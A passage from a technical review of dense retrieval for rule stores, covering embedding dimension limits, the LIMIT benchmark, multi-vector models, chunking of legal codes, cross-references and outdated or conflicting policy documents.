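Bangachev and colleagues show that for sets of k items in a large store of n, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), even with unlimited dimensions. They prove that a dimension proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient to come within a constant factor of that margin. Their proof randomly projects ideal vectors from many dimensions into fewer and shows that this preserves enough of the geometry for suitable queries to exist, but it does not construct those queries. Because the dimension grows only with the logarithm of n, embeddings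 of about 1,000 numbers can in principle serve collections of billions.

In the conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues give the exact ceiling on the gap between the worst document in the set and the best one outside it:

n / √(k (n − 1)(n − k))

For 19 documents out of 698 this limit is 0.233, so the gap of 0.2 in the bank's calculation is only just possible. Once k exceeds about 25, a gap of 0.2 is impossible in any number of dimensions, so no embedding could meet the requirement in the last two columns of the table. Queries with hundreds of right answers still need many dimensions, because the number required grows with k even though the margin must shrink.

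### LIMIT

Weller and colleagues also measured the limit experimentally. They left out the language model and let an optimiser adjust the document and query vectors directly, with one query for every pair of documents. They added documents until the optimiser could no longer get every pair right. A cubic curve fits the breaking points closely, and extrapolating it gives limits of about 66,000 documents for 256 dimensions, 500,000 for 512, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096.

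This seems to be the best case only for that way of optimising, though they present it as the best case for any real model, which would also have to handle language and unseen queries. In theory, five dimensions are enough for pairs in a store of any size. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different loss function (the quantity the optimiser minimises) and succeeded with far fewer dimensions. Wang and colleagues fixed each query at the average of its documents, and the number of dimensions they needed grew only logarithmically with the number of documents.

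The experiment led to a dataset, LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles of invented people and 1,000 questions. Each profile lists about 48 things the person likes, and each question asks who likes one particular thing, such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Exactly two profiles answer each question. The answers all come from the same 46 profiles, which form 1,035 possible pairs, just enough to give each question its own pair.

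A person with a text editor could answer every question, but the leading embedding models of 2025 found less than 20% of the right profiles in their first 100 results. In a small version with only the 46 relevant profiles, no embedding model found all the right ones in its first 20 results. BM25 was close to perfect on the full version because each question shares a rare word with the right profiles. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89% and it did worse than most of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that received all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once, answered every question correctly.

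Researchers disagree about what causes the failures. Weller and colleagues point to embedding dimension, partly because scores rise as embeddings get more dimensions. But S and colleagues point out that five dimensions would suffice, because only two profiles answer each question. Weller and colleagues themselves used an optimiser to fit the 46-profile version into 12 dimensions, while real models with 64 dimensions still failed on it.

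S and colleagues instead blame unfamiliar data. Embedding models are rarely trained on long lists of unrelated items, and the similarity they measure doesn't correspond to "contains this item". Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised the share of right profiles in the first ten results from about 1% to about 40%. Weller and colleagues had also tried fine-tuning, with attributes that did not appear in the test, and reached at most 2.8%. The two studies differ in their models and training data, so it's hard to say which figure is more typical. Both figures are far below BM25's. Fine-tuning also reduced the model's recall on MS MARCO, a standard web search test, by more than 40%.

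S and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that as a store grows, some irrelevant documents will outscore the right one by chance. In a simplified mathematical model, the probability that a random irrelevant document does so is of order exp(−d/ℓ), where d is the embedding dimension, ℓ is the number of items in a document, and constants are left out, so longer lists make this much more likely. A LIMIT profile resembles a fee schedule or a page of exceptions, where each line matters to a different customer. If the model carries over, a bank would benefit from giving each exception its own chunk, although that can separate an exception from the rule it qualifies.

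### What a fixed index would allow

The dimension bounds assume ideally placed document embeddings. A real embedding model places documents by meaning, and a real store needs to return far fewer than all possible sets of documents. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) therefore took the document embeddings as given and asked what recall the best possible query vectors would achieve.

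For each question in a benchmark, a query vector was computed directly from the known answers. A query vector x ranks a right document p above a wrong document w if x · (p − w) is positive. A ranking support vector machine, a method from around 2000, finds an x that satisfies this for every pair of right and wrong documents if one exists, and otherwise keeps the violations small. The recall of the resulting vector is a lower bound on the best possible recall, since the method might miss a better vector.

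Wikum and colleagues applied this to 20 datasets. Twelve came from BRIGHT, whose questions often share few words with the documents that answer them. This makes BRIGHT the closest of their benchmarks to a store of abstract rules. For comparison, they fine-tuned the query side of two embedding models on some of the questions and tested them on the rest. The table shows the results for the larger model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, when it returns exactly as many documents as there are right answers.

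| Dataset | Best possible (at least) | Fine-tuned, training questions | Fine-tuned, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT, average of 12 | 98% | 98% | 25% |
| LIMIT | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 99% | 82% | 36% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| TREC-COVID | 74% | 58% | 47% |

The ceiling was above 95% on 17 of the 20 datasets, even for DistilBERT, a small older model with 768 dimensions. The fine-tuned models exceeded 50% on held-out questions on only three datasets. The ceiling was lowest on TREC-COVID, where a question has 494 right answers on average. The theory predicts that geometry should start to matter when questions have this many right answers.

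A high ceiling doesn't show that the model has arranged the documents sensibly, because the method uses the answers to choose the query. In one of their proofs, Wang and colleagues place the documents completely at random and still find a query for every small set, given enough dimensions. So the ceiling rules out geometry as the main cause of the failures, but it doesn't show that a model could work out the right query vector from the text of a question.

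The training sets were also small, with between 53 and 135 questions for each BRIGHT dataset. A model of this size can memorise the answers to so few questions without learning anything general. More data might help, but results were also poor on FiQA, which had 5,500 training questions. Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 46% on FiQA before fine-tuning and 36% on held-out questions afterwards. Wikum and colleagues used one training recipe throughout and accept that a better one may exist.

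### Why a query encoder can be hard to learn

Wikum and colleagues constructed a retrieval task on which better training cannot close the gap, at least for a large class of learning methods.

In this task, a query is a set of keywords from a vocabulary of P words, and each document has a code of zeros and ones. A hidden rule gives the query a code too, in which each digit depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from some secret list. The right documents are those whose codes match the query's exactly or differ in a few digits. Changing one word can change many digits, so "waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket" may need completely different documents.

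A small neural network can represent the hidden rule and achieve perfect recall, so a good query encoder exists, but finding it is difficult. Wikum and colleagues consider learners that access the training data only through averages over many examples, to within some tolerance τ. Under certain conditions, these learners include neural networks trained in the usual way, by adjusting the model using the average error on a batch.

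They show that there are exponentially many possible hidden rules, and that any two of them agree on a query only as often as they would by chance. Each average the learner asks for lets it distinguish at most (n − 1)/τ² of these rules from noise. The number of averages it needs to do better than returning documents at random is therefore exponential in P.

The result depends on restricting the learner to averages. A learner that looks at individual examples can recover the hidden rule from about 2P of them by solving a system of linear equations. The task is also artificial, as Wikum and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has shown that real policies behave like this. Real requests do somewhat resemble the task, because adding "without" or "joint" can change which policy applies while barely changing the sentence's overall meaning, and embedding models handle such changes badly. The theorem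 makes it plausible that better training won't close the whole gap, but it gives no estimate of how much will remain.

### Several vectors per text

One way to avoid the problem is to use a multi-vector model, which keeps an embedding for every token instead of compressing each text into a single vector. To score a document, the model finds the document's best match for each query token, then adds up or averages the match scores. The word "Quokkas" in a question can match "Quokkas" in a profile directly, and the other 47 items don't dilute that match. When Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned a multi-vector model on LIMIT, it found 99.8% of the answers to held-out questions.

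Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that using multiple vectors per text instead of one can give an exponential advantage. Their queries have m requirements, each of which a document can meet in any of 4m² ways. To rank every matching document above every non-matching one, single vectors need a dimension that grows exponentially with m. With multiple vectors, the total number of values per text grows only in proportion to m⁶. The result has no direct practical use, because the construction gives each document more than 700 million vectors even when m is 2.

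Agarwal and colleagues also built a more realistic test, ANDOR, in which a shopper lists acceptable options in several categories (black or cream, denim or satin) and a product must match at least one option in each. The most informative comparison uses Jina Embeddings v4, which can produce either single-vector or multi-vector representations. After the researchers fine-tuned both versions together, the multi-vector version found about twice as many of the right products as the single-vector version in its first two results, and 62% more in its first 100.

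They take this as evidence of a fundamental gap in what the representations can express, which seems too strong. Each test query has exactly two correct products, so by S and colleagues' argument five dimensions could represent the whole test. The experiment is better evidence that multi-vector models learn this kind of matching more easily, which may be what matters to someone choosing a search engine.

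Many rules have the same logical form as these queries. For example, a fee waiver might require a student or youth account, and a balance or monthly deposit above some amount. But in ANDOR the requirements are in the query, whereas in a rule store they are in the document and the facts come from the customer's situation. The usual multi-vector score checks whether every part of the query has a match in the document. A rule store needs to check the reverse, whether every condition in the rule has a match in the customer's situation. A developer could reverse the scoring, but these experiments don't test that.

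Multi-vector models aren't better at every task, either. On the BRIGHT datasets, the fine-tuned multi-vector model averaged 18% on held-out questions, compared with 25% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a much larger model. The difference in size makes the comparison less reliable, but matching words to words probably helps less when the question and answer share few words.

*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries a different remedy that keeps the existing embedding model. It takes the model's internal representation of each token, before the model combines these representations into one vector. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, converts each representation into a few active features out of a possible 32,768. Some features correspond to a word and others to a topic. The system then runs BM25 on the features as if they were words.

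On LIMIT, this raised the recall of Contriever, an older embedding model, from 5% to 73% in the first 100 results, compared with 96% for ordinary BM25. On a broad collection of standard tests, it improved Contriever clearly and a stronger model, Nomic, only slightly. Contriever itself did not change, so its token representations must already have contained the information needed to answer most of the LIMIT questions, even though the usual single-vector score does not capture it.

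### Indexes that skip documents

The search described so far compares the query with every document. Large systems often use an approximate nearest-neighbour index instead, which saves time or memory but may miss the closest chunk. There are two common ways to build such an index.

An index such as HNSW compares the query with only a small part of the stored embeddings. The search follows links from one embedding to its neighbours and stops when none of them is closer to the query, so it can miss the closest embeddings in the store. Engineers can let it explore more candidates, which makes it slower but more accurate.

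An index can also store each number with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Engineers measure the lost accuracy by checking how often the true nearest neighbour is still among the first k results, as *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) does. This kind of recall compares the results with those of an exact search on the same embeddings. It doesn't measure the share of needed passages that were found, so an index can score 100% and still miss the rule that applies.

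*Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026) reports that on SciFact, with the embedding model BGE, a search using 4 bits per number returned the same top document as an exact search for 94% of queries. With 3 bits, it did so for 87%. In a test with 300 questions from a different dataset, the first five results contained a relevant passage for 70% of questions at full precision and 60% at 2 bits.

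Developers can also quantize the embedding model itself. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) found that this changed the top result for 14% to 46% of queries, even in models that had kept their accuracy on classification tasks. The paper also proves that the top result stays the same whenever its score exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice the largest rounding error. Few retrieval queries have such a lead, because training compares the right document with only a sample of wrong ones and does not push the top two scores apart. Rounding probably does the most harm to searches over near-duplicate policies, such as two notices about the same promotion with different dates.

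A bank with 698 documents doesn't need approximate indexes or compressed embeddings. Comparing a query with every document takes about 179,000 multiplications at 256 dimensions, which an ordinary computer does in well under a millisecond. At full precision, the embeddings take up less than a megabyte. Approximate indexes become worthwhile somewhere in the hundreds of thousands or millions of chunks, such as in a collection of all of a large country's regulations and court decisions.

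### The limit that binds an ordinary rule store

The query encoder is therefore the main constraint on dense retrieval for a store like the bank's. The bank's embeddings have several times as many dimensions as the theory requires, and the bank can search them exactly, but its embedding model may still map a customer's message to a vector far from those of the right policies. Longer embeddings from the same model would probably help only a little.

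The small store does make other remedies practical. A hundred results are a tiny fraction of LIMIT's 50,000 profiles but a seventh of the bank's documents, so the bank can pass a much larger share of its documents to a reranker than a web search engine could. It can also run BM25 or a multi-vector model alongside the dense search with little extra computation. These methods tend to fail on different queries. On LIMIT, BM25 found almost everything until the wording changed, and then its results worsened more than those of the embedding models.

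Fine-tuning on the bank's own requests is riskier, given what happened on FiQA. If the bank tries it, it should keep some requests out of the training data and measure recall on those, because recall on the training requests could be misleading. On the BRIGHT datasets, Qwen3-Embedding-4B had a recall of 98% on the questions it was trained on, but it missed three quarters of the relevant documents on new questions from the same datasets.

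## Rules divided among several passages

Finding the best-matching passage is enough only if that passage contains the whole rule, and in law and company policy it often doesn't. Someone asked South Korea's National Fire Agency whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is a "windowless floor", which needs extra equipment such as sprinklers. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) traces the answer through two decrees. The first, on fire safety, defines a windowless floor as one whose openings cover no more than a thirtieth of the floor area. It takes its definition of "floor area" from the second, a decree under the Building Act, which measures from the centrelines of walls and columns. The answer therefore depends on the second decree, although the question closely resembles the first.

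*Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) describes how provisions of the German Civil Code depend on each other. Some references are explicit. For example, the section on a buyer's remedies for defective goods refers to at least five other sections by number. Others are implicit, as when a section uses the word "consumer" and relies on the definition in § 13 without citing it.

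Questions that depend on several passages are common in legal practice. *GreekBarRetrieval* (Beta, Chlapanis and colleagues, 2026) took 283 questions from the Greek bar exam and recorded which articles of law the official solutions cite. Of these questions, 57% need more than one article, 10% need more than five, and 21% need articles from more than one legal code.

### A well-cited wrong answer

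Suppose a student asks the bank, "Can I get this month's account fee back?" The answer depends on five passages, invented here for illustration:

| Passage | Text |
|---|---|
| General rule | The bank refunds the monthly fee to qualifying students on request. |
| Definition | A qualifying student is an account holder under 25 in full-time education. |
| Threshold, in a table | Student Checking: minimum average balance $300 |
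| Cross-reference | Section 8 limits apply. (Section 8 allows one refund a year.) |
| Exception | Accounts overdrawn for more than five days are ineligible for adjustments in that period. |

The first two passages share words or a topic with the request. The exception mentions neither students nor refunds, so a search could easily miss it. If it does, the agent checks the customer's age, enrolment, balance and past refunds, pays the refund and cites the refund policy. The policy is real and supports everything the agent wrote, but the refund breaks the rules because the account was overdrawn for eight days.

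Checking whether the retrieved text supports an answer doesn't catch this kind of error. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) measured support and correctness separately, using 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and a collection of 4,876 passages. With OpenAI's largest embedding model, the retrieved passages supported 91.5% of answers, but only 76.5% were correct, so at least 15% were both supported and wrong.

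Butler and Butler combined three embedding models with two language models. The best embedding model found the right passage for 86% of questions, compared with 52% and 53% for the others, and raised correctness to 94%. Changing the language model made less than two points' difference. Their company sells the best embedding model, so the results call for some caution. They also wrote each question so that, as far as possible, a single passage would answer it, and the search has more chances to fail when a question depends on five passages.

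*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, treats omitting an exception as a separate type of error, but counts it only if the exception changes the outcome. For most students who ask for a refund, the overdraft exception doesn't change the outcome. A bank that tests its agent only with accounts in good standing wouldn't discover that the agent can't find the exception.

### How misses compound

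If the search finds each of the five passages 95% of the time and the misses are independent, it finds all five 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With 19 passages, about as many as an average τ-Banking task requires, it finds all of them 38% of the time.

Misses are rarely independent, though. The table shows how their distribution affects the result for five passages when the search still finds each one 95% of the time.

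| Distribution of misses | All five found |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same request | 75% |
| Independent | 77% |
| Concentrated in hard requests | 86% |
| Always all five together | 95% |

The 86% figure assumes that the search has a 59% chance of finding each passage for a tenth of requests and a 99% chance for the rest. The share of requests that get all five passages can't fall below 75%, because each passage is missing from 5% of requests, so at most 25% of requests can lack one. Independence is therefore close to the worst case when recall is high, so it is a sensible assumption for planning. It is less informative when recall is low. If the search finds each passage only 60% of the time, assuming independence gives 8%, but the true figure could be anything from 0% to 60%.

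The system misses several passages on the same request when the request is vague and resembles none of them, or when it can reach one passage only through a reference in another. Misses can also fall on different requests, because the top-k has limited places and retrieving one passage can push out another. For example, several near-identical pages about student accounts might fill the results and push out the exception.

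It probably matters more that some passages are harder to find than others. Suppose the search finds four of the five passages 95% of the time and the exception 50% of the time. Average recall is 86%, but if the misses are independent, the search finds all five only 41% of the time. Even if the misses were correlated, that figure could not exceed 50%.

*NitiBench* (2025), a study of Thai financial law, measured how often retrieval finds some of the relevant law and how often it finds all of it. It includes 50 real tax cases, which need about three sections of law each. With the embedding model BGE-M3, the first ten results contained at least one needed section in 82% of cases but all of them in only 36%. Average recall was 56%. If every case needed exactly three sections and misses were independent, the same recall would find at least one section in 91% of cases and all three in 17%. The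 actual figures are closer together, which suggests that misses cluster in hard cases, although cases that need only one or two sections would have a similar effect.

The researchers also fine-tuned BGE-M3 on questions about Thai financial law. On a separate test where each question needs one section, recall in the first ten results rose from 92% to 94%. In the tax cases, however, the share of cases where the search found every needed section fell from 36% to 28%. The drop is only four cases, but it is a reason to test a rule store's search on questions that need several passages as well as on those that need one.

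### What chunking cuts

A chunk boundary can separate a rule's condition from its consequence. Prior and colleagues give an example from § 112 of the German Civil Code. Under its first sentence, if a minor's legal representative authorises the minor to run a business, with the family court's approval, the minor has unlimited capacity to make contracts for it. The second sentence excludes transactions for which the representative needs the court's approval. A language model chose the chunk boundaries and put one between these two sentences. A search that returned only the first chunk would omit the exception and make the minor's capacity appear broader than it is.

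Fixed-size chunks are cut without regard to such connections. *NitiBench* tested several simple ways of splitting 35 Thai laws. The best one split the text at line breaks into chunks of up to 553 characters, and 32% of sections still did not fit whole into any chunk. OpenAI's default chunks of 800 tokens are longer and would probably break up far fewer sections.

In the researchers' comparison, such chunks had a recall of 93.5%, only slightly below the 94.2% for chunks that each contained one complete section. But to make the comparison fair, the researchers removed the sections that the simple method had broken, along with the questions that depended on them. This left 70% of the single-section questions and 38% of the tax cases. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the damage that the simple method might be expected to cause.

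Prior and colleagues tested 21 chunking methods on 525 questions from laypeople about the German Civil Code. Chunks that followed the law's own divisions worked best. The first ten sections returned included 47% of the needed ones when chunks were subsections and 46% when they were whole sections. Fixed-size chunks and those with boundaries chosen by a language model did worst. Single-sentence chunks did not differ significantly from whole sections, but the system counted a whole section as found if any chunk from it matched. The results therefore measure how well each kind of chunk locates a section and don't cover the harm of giving a model only part of one.

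Chunks that follow the law's divisions can also be too small. In Polish statutes, a sentence such as "The minister shall determine, by means of a regulation:" often introduces a numbered list. If every item becomes its own chunk, the items lose the words that state who must do what. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) found that such lists confused the language model that wrote its benchmark questions. Five of the six faulty questions in a sample of 28 came from these lists.

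Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, prefer fixed chunks of 600 tokens because legal articles vary so much in length. They didn't test chunks based on articles, but the concern is reasonable. The Greek articles average 108 words and the longest has 3,778, which is a lot to compress into one embedding. Searching over subsections and then returning the full section seems better than using either fixed chunks or whole articles, because a subsection is easier to match and the model still receives any exception stated in the next sentence.

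Returning the surrounding section with each result adds text. Siddig, Tugeev and Georges (2026), in *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph*, used the facts of 12,037 cases from Germany's Federal Court of Justice as queries and measured what share of the court's citations the search found. When they returned the section around each of the five best subsections, recall rose from about 10% to 15%, but the average result grew from 71 to 415 words. Recall per word fell by almost three quarters, and Siddig and colleagues conclude that the choice of chunk matters more than adding text afterwards. For a rule store, the extra text still looks worthwhile, because a current model can easily handle the roughly 2,000 words in five such results, and missing an exception can have serious consequences.

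### Following cross-references

Returning the whole section doesn't help when the rest of the rule is in another document. If the text cites that document, a program can fetch it. *Bundesrecht* (2026) provides software that recognises references in German law and finds the provisions they point to. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a simpler version for the Japanese Civil Code. This version typically expands ten retrieved articles to between 11 and 17.

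Chae and colleagues use citations to reorder the results. Their collection has 4,467 provisions and 876 real questions that the fire agency answered. Each provision n starts with its dense retrieval score S(n) and receives a bonus from the top results that cite it:

B(n) = (1 / L(n)) × Σ S(s) / L(s)

new score = S(n) + β × B(n) × (1 − S(n))

The sum runs over the top results s that cite n. L grows with the logarithm of the number of links, so little of the bonus passes from provisions that cite many others or to provisions that many others cite. The constant β sets the weight of the bonus. The factor 1 − S(n) gives most of the bonus to provisions that least resemble the question.

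The table compares this with NitiLink, the *NitiBench* researchers' tool, which adds every section that the first ten results cite.

| Test | Recall without links | Recall with links |
|---|---|---|
| Korean fire safety, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, first 10 | 48.7% | 53.3% |
| Korean fire safety, BGE-M3, first 10 | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Thai tax cases, first 10 plus cited sections | 49.9% | 60.2% |
| Thai single-section questions, first 10 plus cited sections | 93.8% | 94.0% |

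Chae and colleagues call the improvement substantial, which is more accurate for the first embedding model than for the second. Results improved most on the Thai tax cases, but there the system could return more than ten sections, while in the Korean test a cited provision had to replace another result.

Finding more of the law didn't lead to better answers in the tax cases. When GPT-4o received the cited sections, its average score for covering the points in the official answer fell from 50 to 45 out of 100. Each of the 50 answers could score 0, 50 or 100, so the drop equals a net loss of 50 points on each of five answers and may be due to chance. The added text may also have distracted GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

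These systems, like the one Siddig and colleagues tested, follow links only from a retrieved provision to those it cites. But an exception often cites the general rule without being cited by it. The bank's page on requesting a higher credit limit, for example, may not mention disputes, so following its references would never lead to the dispute policy. *NitiBench* acknowledges this limitation of its tool. A system that has found a general rule should therefore also fetch the passages that cite it, with some limit when there are hundreds. None of these experiments shows how much that would help with exceptions.

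Some provisions are nearly impossible to find until someone resolves their references to other sections. Jalocha and Michelsen cite a Danish section under which the state bears the costs of "the impartial consulting function according to section 163". That section establishes whether the state pays for free counselling for disabled children, but only section 163 mentions children or free advice.

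The test set contained 158 Danish and 300 Polish questions of this kind, and excluded any question for which BM25 or BGE-M3 ranked the right chunk in the first ten. A language model then read each law in full and wrote a short introduction to every chunk, which was added to the chunk before indexing. With these introductions, BGE-M3 ranked the right chunk in the first ten for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones.

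Jalocha and Michelsen examined four of the remaining failures in the Polish set and found that the introductions had added no useful context. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the model that wrote the introductions. To avoid this problem, a program could copy the text of section 163 into the section that cites it before indexing. The copies would need updating whenever the cited section changed. Prior and colleagues suggest a similar approach but have not tested it.

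### Graphs of provisions

A knowledge graph stores duties, definitions, risks and other items as nodes, with labelled links between them. An agent can follow a link from a duty to its conditions without writing a new search query. In *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026) had five language models build graphs from the EU AI Act and two sets of guidance on AI risks. The models then used their own graphs to answer 42 questions. For questions that a routing step classified as simple, the system retrieved the five best matches and the neighbours of the top three. For the others, the model explored the graph in up to seven steps.

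When GPT-5 mini explored the graph, it collected 5.9 pieces of evidence per question and did at least as well as with the simple method on questions that required several steps or several documents. Two smaller models, with 20 billion and 3 billion parameters, collected only 0.5 pieces on average, so they often answered without any evidence from the graph. On questions that spanned several documents, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.71 with one of its graphs, compared with 0.87 with no documents.

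The evidence for Baldwin and Ghanavati's conclusion that exploration harms smaller models is weak. The test had only five questions of this type, and the same model's score did not change with its other graph. The 20-billion-parameter model improved on the harder questions despite collecting little evidence. Each model also built its own graph, so a poor graph could explain a poor result. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a small model often can't use the exploration tools, and that a system built on one should fetch neighbouring provisions automatically.

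The experiment doesn't show whether a graph is better than ordinary search, because the baseline models received no documents. Graphs can also have the same weaknesses as search. Baldwin and Ghanavati linked the three documents by comparing embeddings of their contents. When asked about unbiased training data, GPT-5 mini missed a relevant entry on data poisoning in one of its graphs, because texts about poisoning and bias share little vocabulary.

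*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) objects that such graphs replace the law's own hierarchy with one that a language model has inferred. For statutes, it makes sense to start with the official structure and explicit citations, which a program can extract reliably. Company policies often lack numbered references, so someone has to write the links or check the ones a model proposes.

### Searching for each part

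A system can also search separately for each part of the rule. *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions that depend on several provisions, includes a method in which the model guesses the wording of each provision and searches for it.

Beta and colleagues tested a method in which a language model searches repeatedly. It writes a query in legal terms, reads the first 100 results, keeps the useful ones, and then writes another query from a different legal angle, for up to ten rounds. With BM25 as the search engine, recall (the share of needed articles that appear in the first ten results) rose from 16% to 52%. Rewriting the query only once raised it to 30%. The best embedding model reached 48% without any rewriting, so most of the gain may come from making up for BM25's difficulty with everyday language.

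*Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (Cengiz, 2026) found that rewriting did not help in a test with 300 Polish exam questions and 82,508 articles. This result probably differs from the Greek one because each Polish question names the law it is about, whereas the Greek questions describe events in ordinary words. Nearly all the Polish questions have a single governing article. A reranker raised the share of questions with the right article in first place by 27.6 percentage points, but the best system's advantage over the others had disappeared by the tenth result. When a rule is divided among several passages, the rank of the first passage matters less than whether the last one falls within the cutoff.

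Deciding when to stop searching is difficult. In *LegalMALR* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system for Chinese statutes, a planning model checks after each search whether the results cover the question well enough. But the model can't detect that an exception is missing if it has no information that the exception exists. *LEGO* (2026) includes a separate reasoning step for special rules and exceptions before the model reaches its conclusion. A designer could add a similar step to the search by requiring a query such as "when is a fee refund not allowed?" whenever the agent finds a general rule on refunds.

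### Finding every obligation

Compliance staff often need all the obligations that apply to an activity. *RIRAG* (2024) introduced ObliQA, a set of questions about the financial regulations of Abu Dhabi Global Market. Some of the questions draw on several passages. A language model wrote them from passages that contain obligations, so definitions and exceptions that impose no duty of their own were not used as sources, although they can determine whether a duty applies.

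*AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (2024), an entry in a competition based on this task, instructs the model to address every obligation it receives. This guards against omissions when the model writes the answer, but it can't restore an obligation that the search failed to return.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tests a similar task, surveying the unemployment insurance laws of US states. To save computation, the researchers restricted one system to provisions that matched lists of expected terms. They suspect that the lists caused some of its misses, because states word similar rules differently.

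The bank's store is small enough to do without such a filter. A language model could read all 698 documents in batches and list every passage that restricts a particular action, such as refunding a fee or raising a credit limit. The agent can take only a limited number of actions, so the bank could prepare these lists in advance, have staff check them, and repeat the process when a policy changes. Whenever the agent was about to act, the software would give the model the list for that action. The list would include the overdraft exception even though nothing in the student's request resembles it.

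## Outdated, conflicting and planted text in the rule store

Besides notices of expired promotions, a search may return other text that nobody should follow. Suppose the bank's store holds four documents about credit limits and disputes: the policy in force, last year's version (which allowed increases during a dispute), a draft that the legal team rejected, and a blog post that explains the policy to new staff. All four cover the same topic in much the same words, so any of the search methods may give them similar scores. They differ in who issued them, whether they are in force and whom they bind, but similarity scores don't measure these differences.

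Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, tested how much this matters with 547 questions about five British Acts of Parliament, stored in 355 versions. With plain dense retrieval, language models answered 21% to 26% of the questions correctly. A system that first identified the version and then searched only within it answered 68% to 75% correctly. In a similar test on software documentation, one model scored 41% with plain retrieval, 86% with a simple filter on document and version, and 94% with an added index of the changes between versions. Most of the questions were designed to depend on the version, so a bank whose customers mostly ask about current rules should expect a smaller difference.

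### Replaced rules

The document that replaces a rule may not resemble the request. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a software vulnerability is still unpatched. The original warning closely matches the question and states that no fix exists, while the release note announcing the fix ranks 420th among 2,300 documents.

Bacellar gives two conditions for a set of results R to be safe. Let A be the documents that a similarity search finds, and cl(A) those documents plus everything that replaces any of them, directly or through a chain. Let front(cl(A)) be the members of cl(A) that nothing has replaced. Then

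1. front(cl(A)) ⊆ R, so the results contain every document in the chain that is still in force.
2. For every replaced document in R, R also contains a document that replaces it.

To meet these conditions, a system can search by similarity, use the identifier of the product, case or drug to look up later documents about it, and keep the documents still in force. The table shows how often the first five results met the test.

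| Collection | Dense retrieval | With the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Security advisories | 27% | 98% |
| Overruled US Supreme Court decisions | 17% | 93% |
| US drug approvals and recalls | 6% | 77% |

The lookup needs a reliable identifier. It did worst on the drug records, where several unrelated chains of documents can concern the same drug. A bank could give each policy a number that its later versions keep.

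A model that receives an outdated document often answers from it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed. They gave models an outdated document on questions that the models had answered correctly without one. With no instruction to trust the document, Llama switched to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and Qwen in 37%. These are 2024 models, but in a separate test one outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5. A bank's agent is probably more vulnerable, because it has no prior knowledge of the bank's policies to compare with an old version.

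Showing the models the dates helped only a little. When Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date of the question in 50 cases, keeping the old document the same, the models barely adjusted their answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. Any old policy that has to reach the model should therefore come with a sentence such as "This policy stopped applying on 12 November."

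Ranking newer documents higher helps less. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and only when the dates were accurate. The newest document is also sometimes the wrong one. Stuhlmann and colleagues point out that Python 3.6.15 has more recent documentation than Python 3.8.10, because developers maintained both versions in parallel. A bank might likewise revise the terms of a discontinued card after publishing the terms of its replacement.

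The rule store has to keep old rules, because a fee charged in March may depend on the policy in force then. The system has to compare a policy's dates with the date of the event, which may not be the date of the conversation. *TimelyRAG* (2026) adds that the system should compare dates for each clause, since an amendment may change only one clause.

### Rules for other people and rules that conflict

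Rules for different regions or types of customer can be nearly identical. In *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Google's hosted file search, on its standard settings, with DeepKnown, a system that selects documents by version, region and subject before the model answers. They tested both on about 73,000 Chinese government documents. When asked about a prefecture's housing targets, Google's service cited 35 documents and gave county figures that didn't match the prefecture-wide targets.

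DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 on 200 questions, against 88.1 for the hosted service. The gap probably overstates the value of selecting by version and region. The two systems use different language models and indexes, and the company that sells DeepKnown ran the test. The hosted service also scored zero automatically on eight questions because it returned nothing or cited no source, which accounts for up to 4 points of the 9.6-point gap.

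Two rules that are both in force can also conflict for the same customer. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tests company search systems on contradictory passages, but these were so rare in ordinary logs that the benchmark needed artificial ones. A bank that tests its agent on a sample of past requests may therefore never see how the agent handles a conflict.

Lawyers traditionally resolve such cases by three principles: a higher authority prevails over a lower one, a later rule over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. A program can apply these principles if the store records each rule's issuer, date and coverage. But the principles can give different answers, as when an old rule about student accounts conflicts with a new one about all accounts, so the bank has to decide which principle comes first. Bacellar's proofs assume a single order of precedence and leave combining several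 orders as an open problem.

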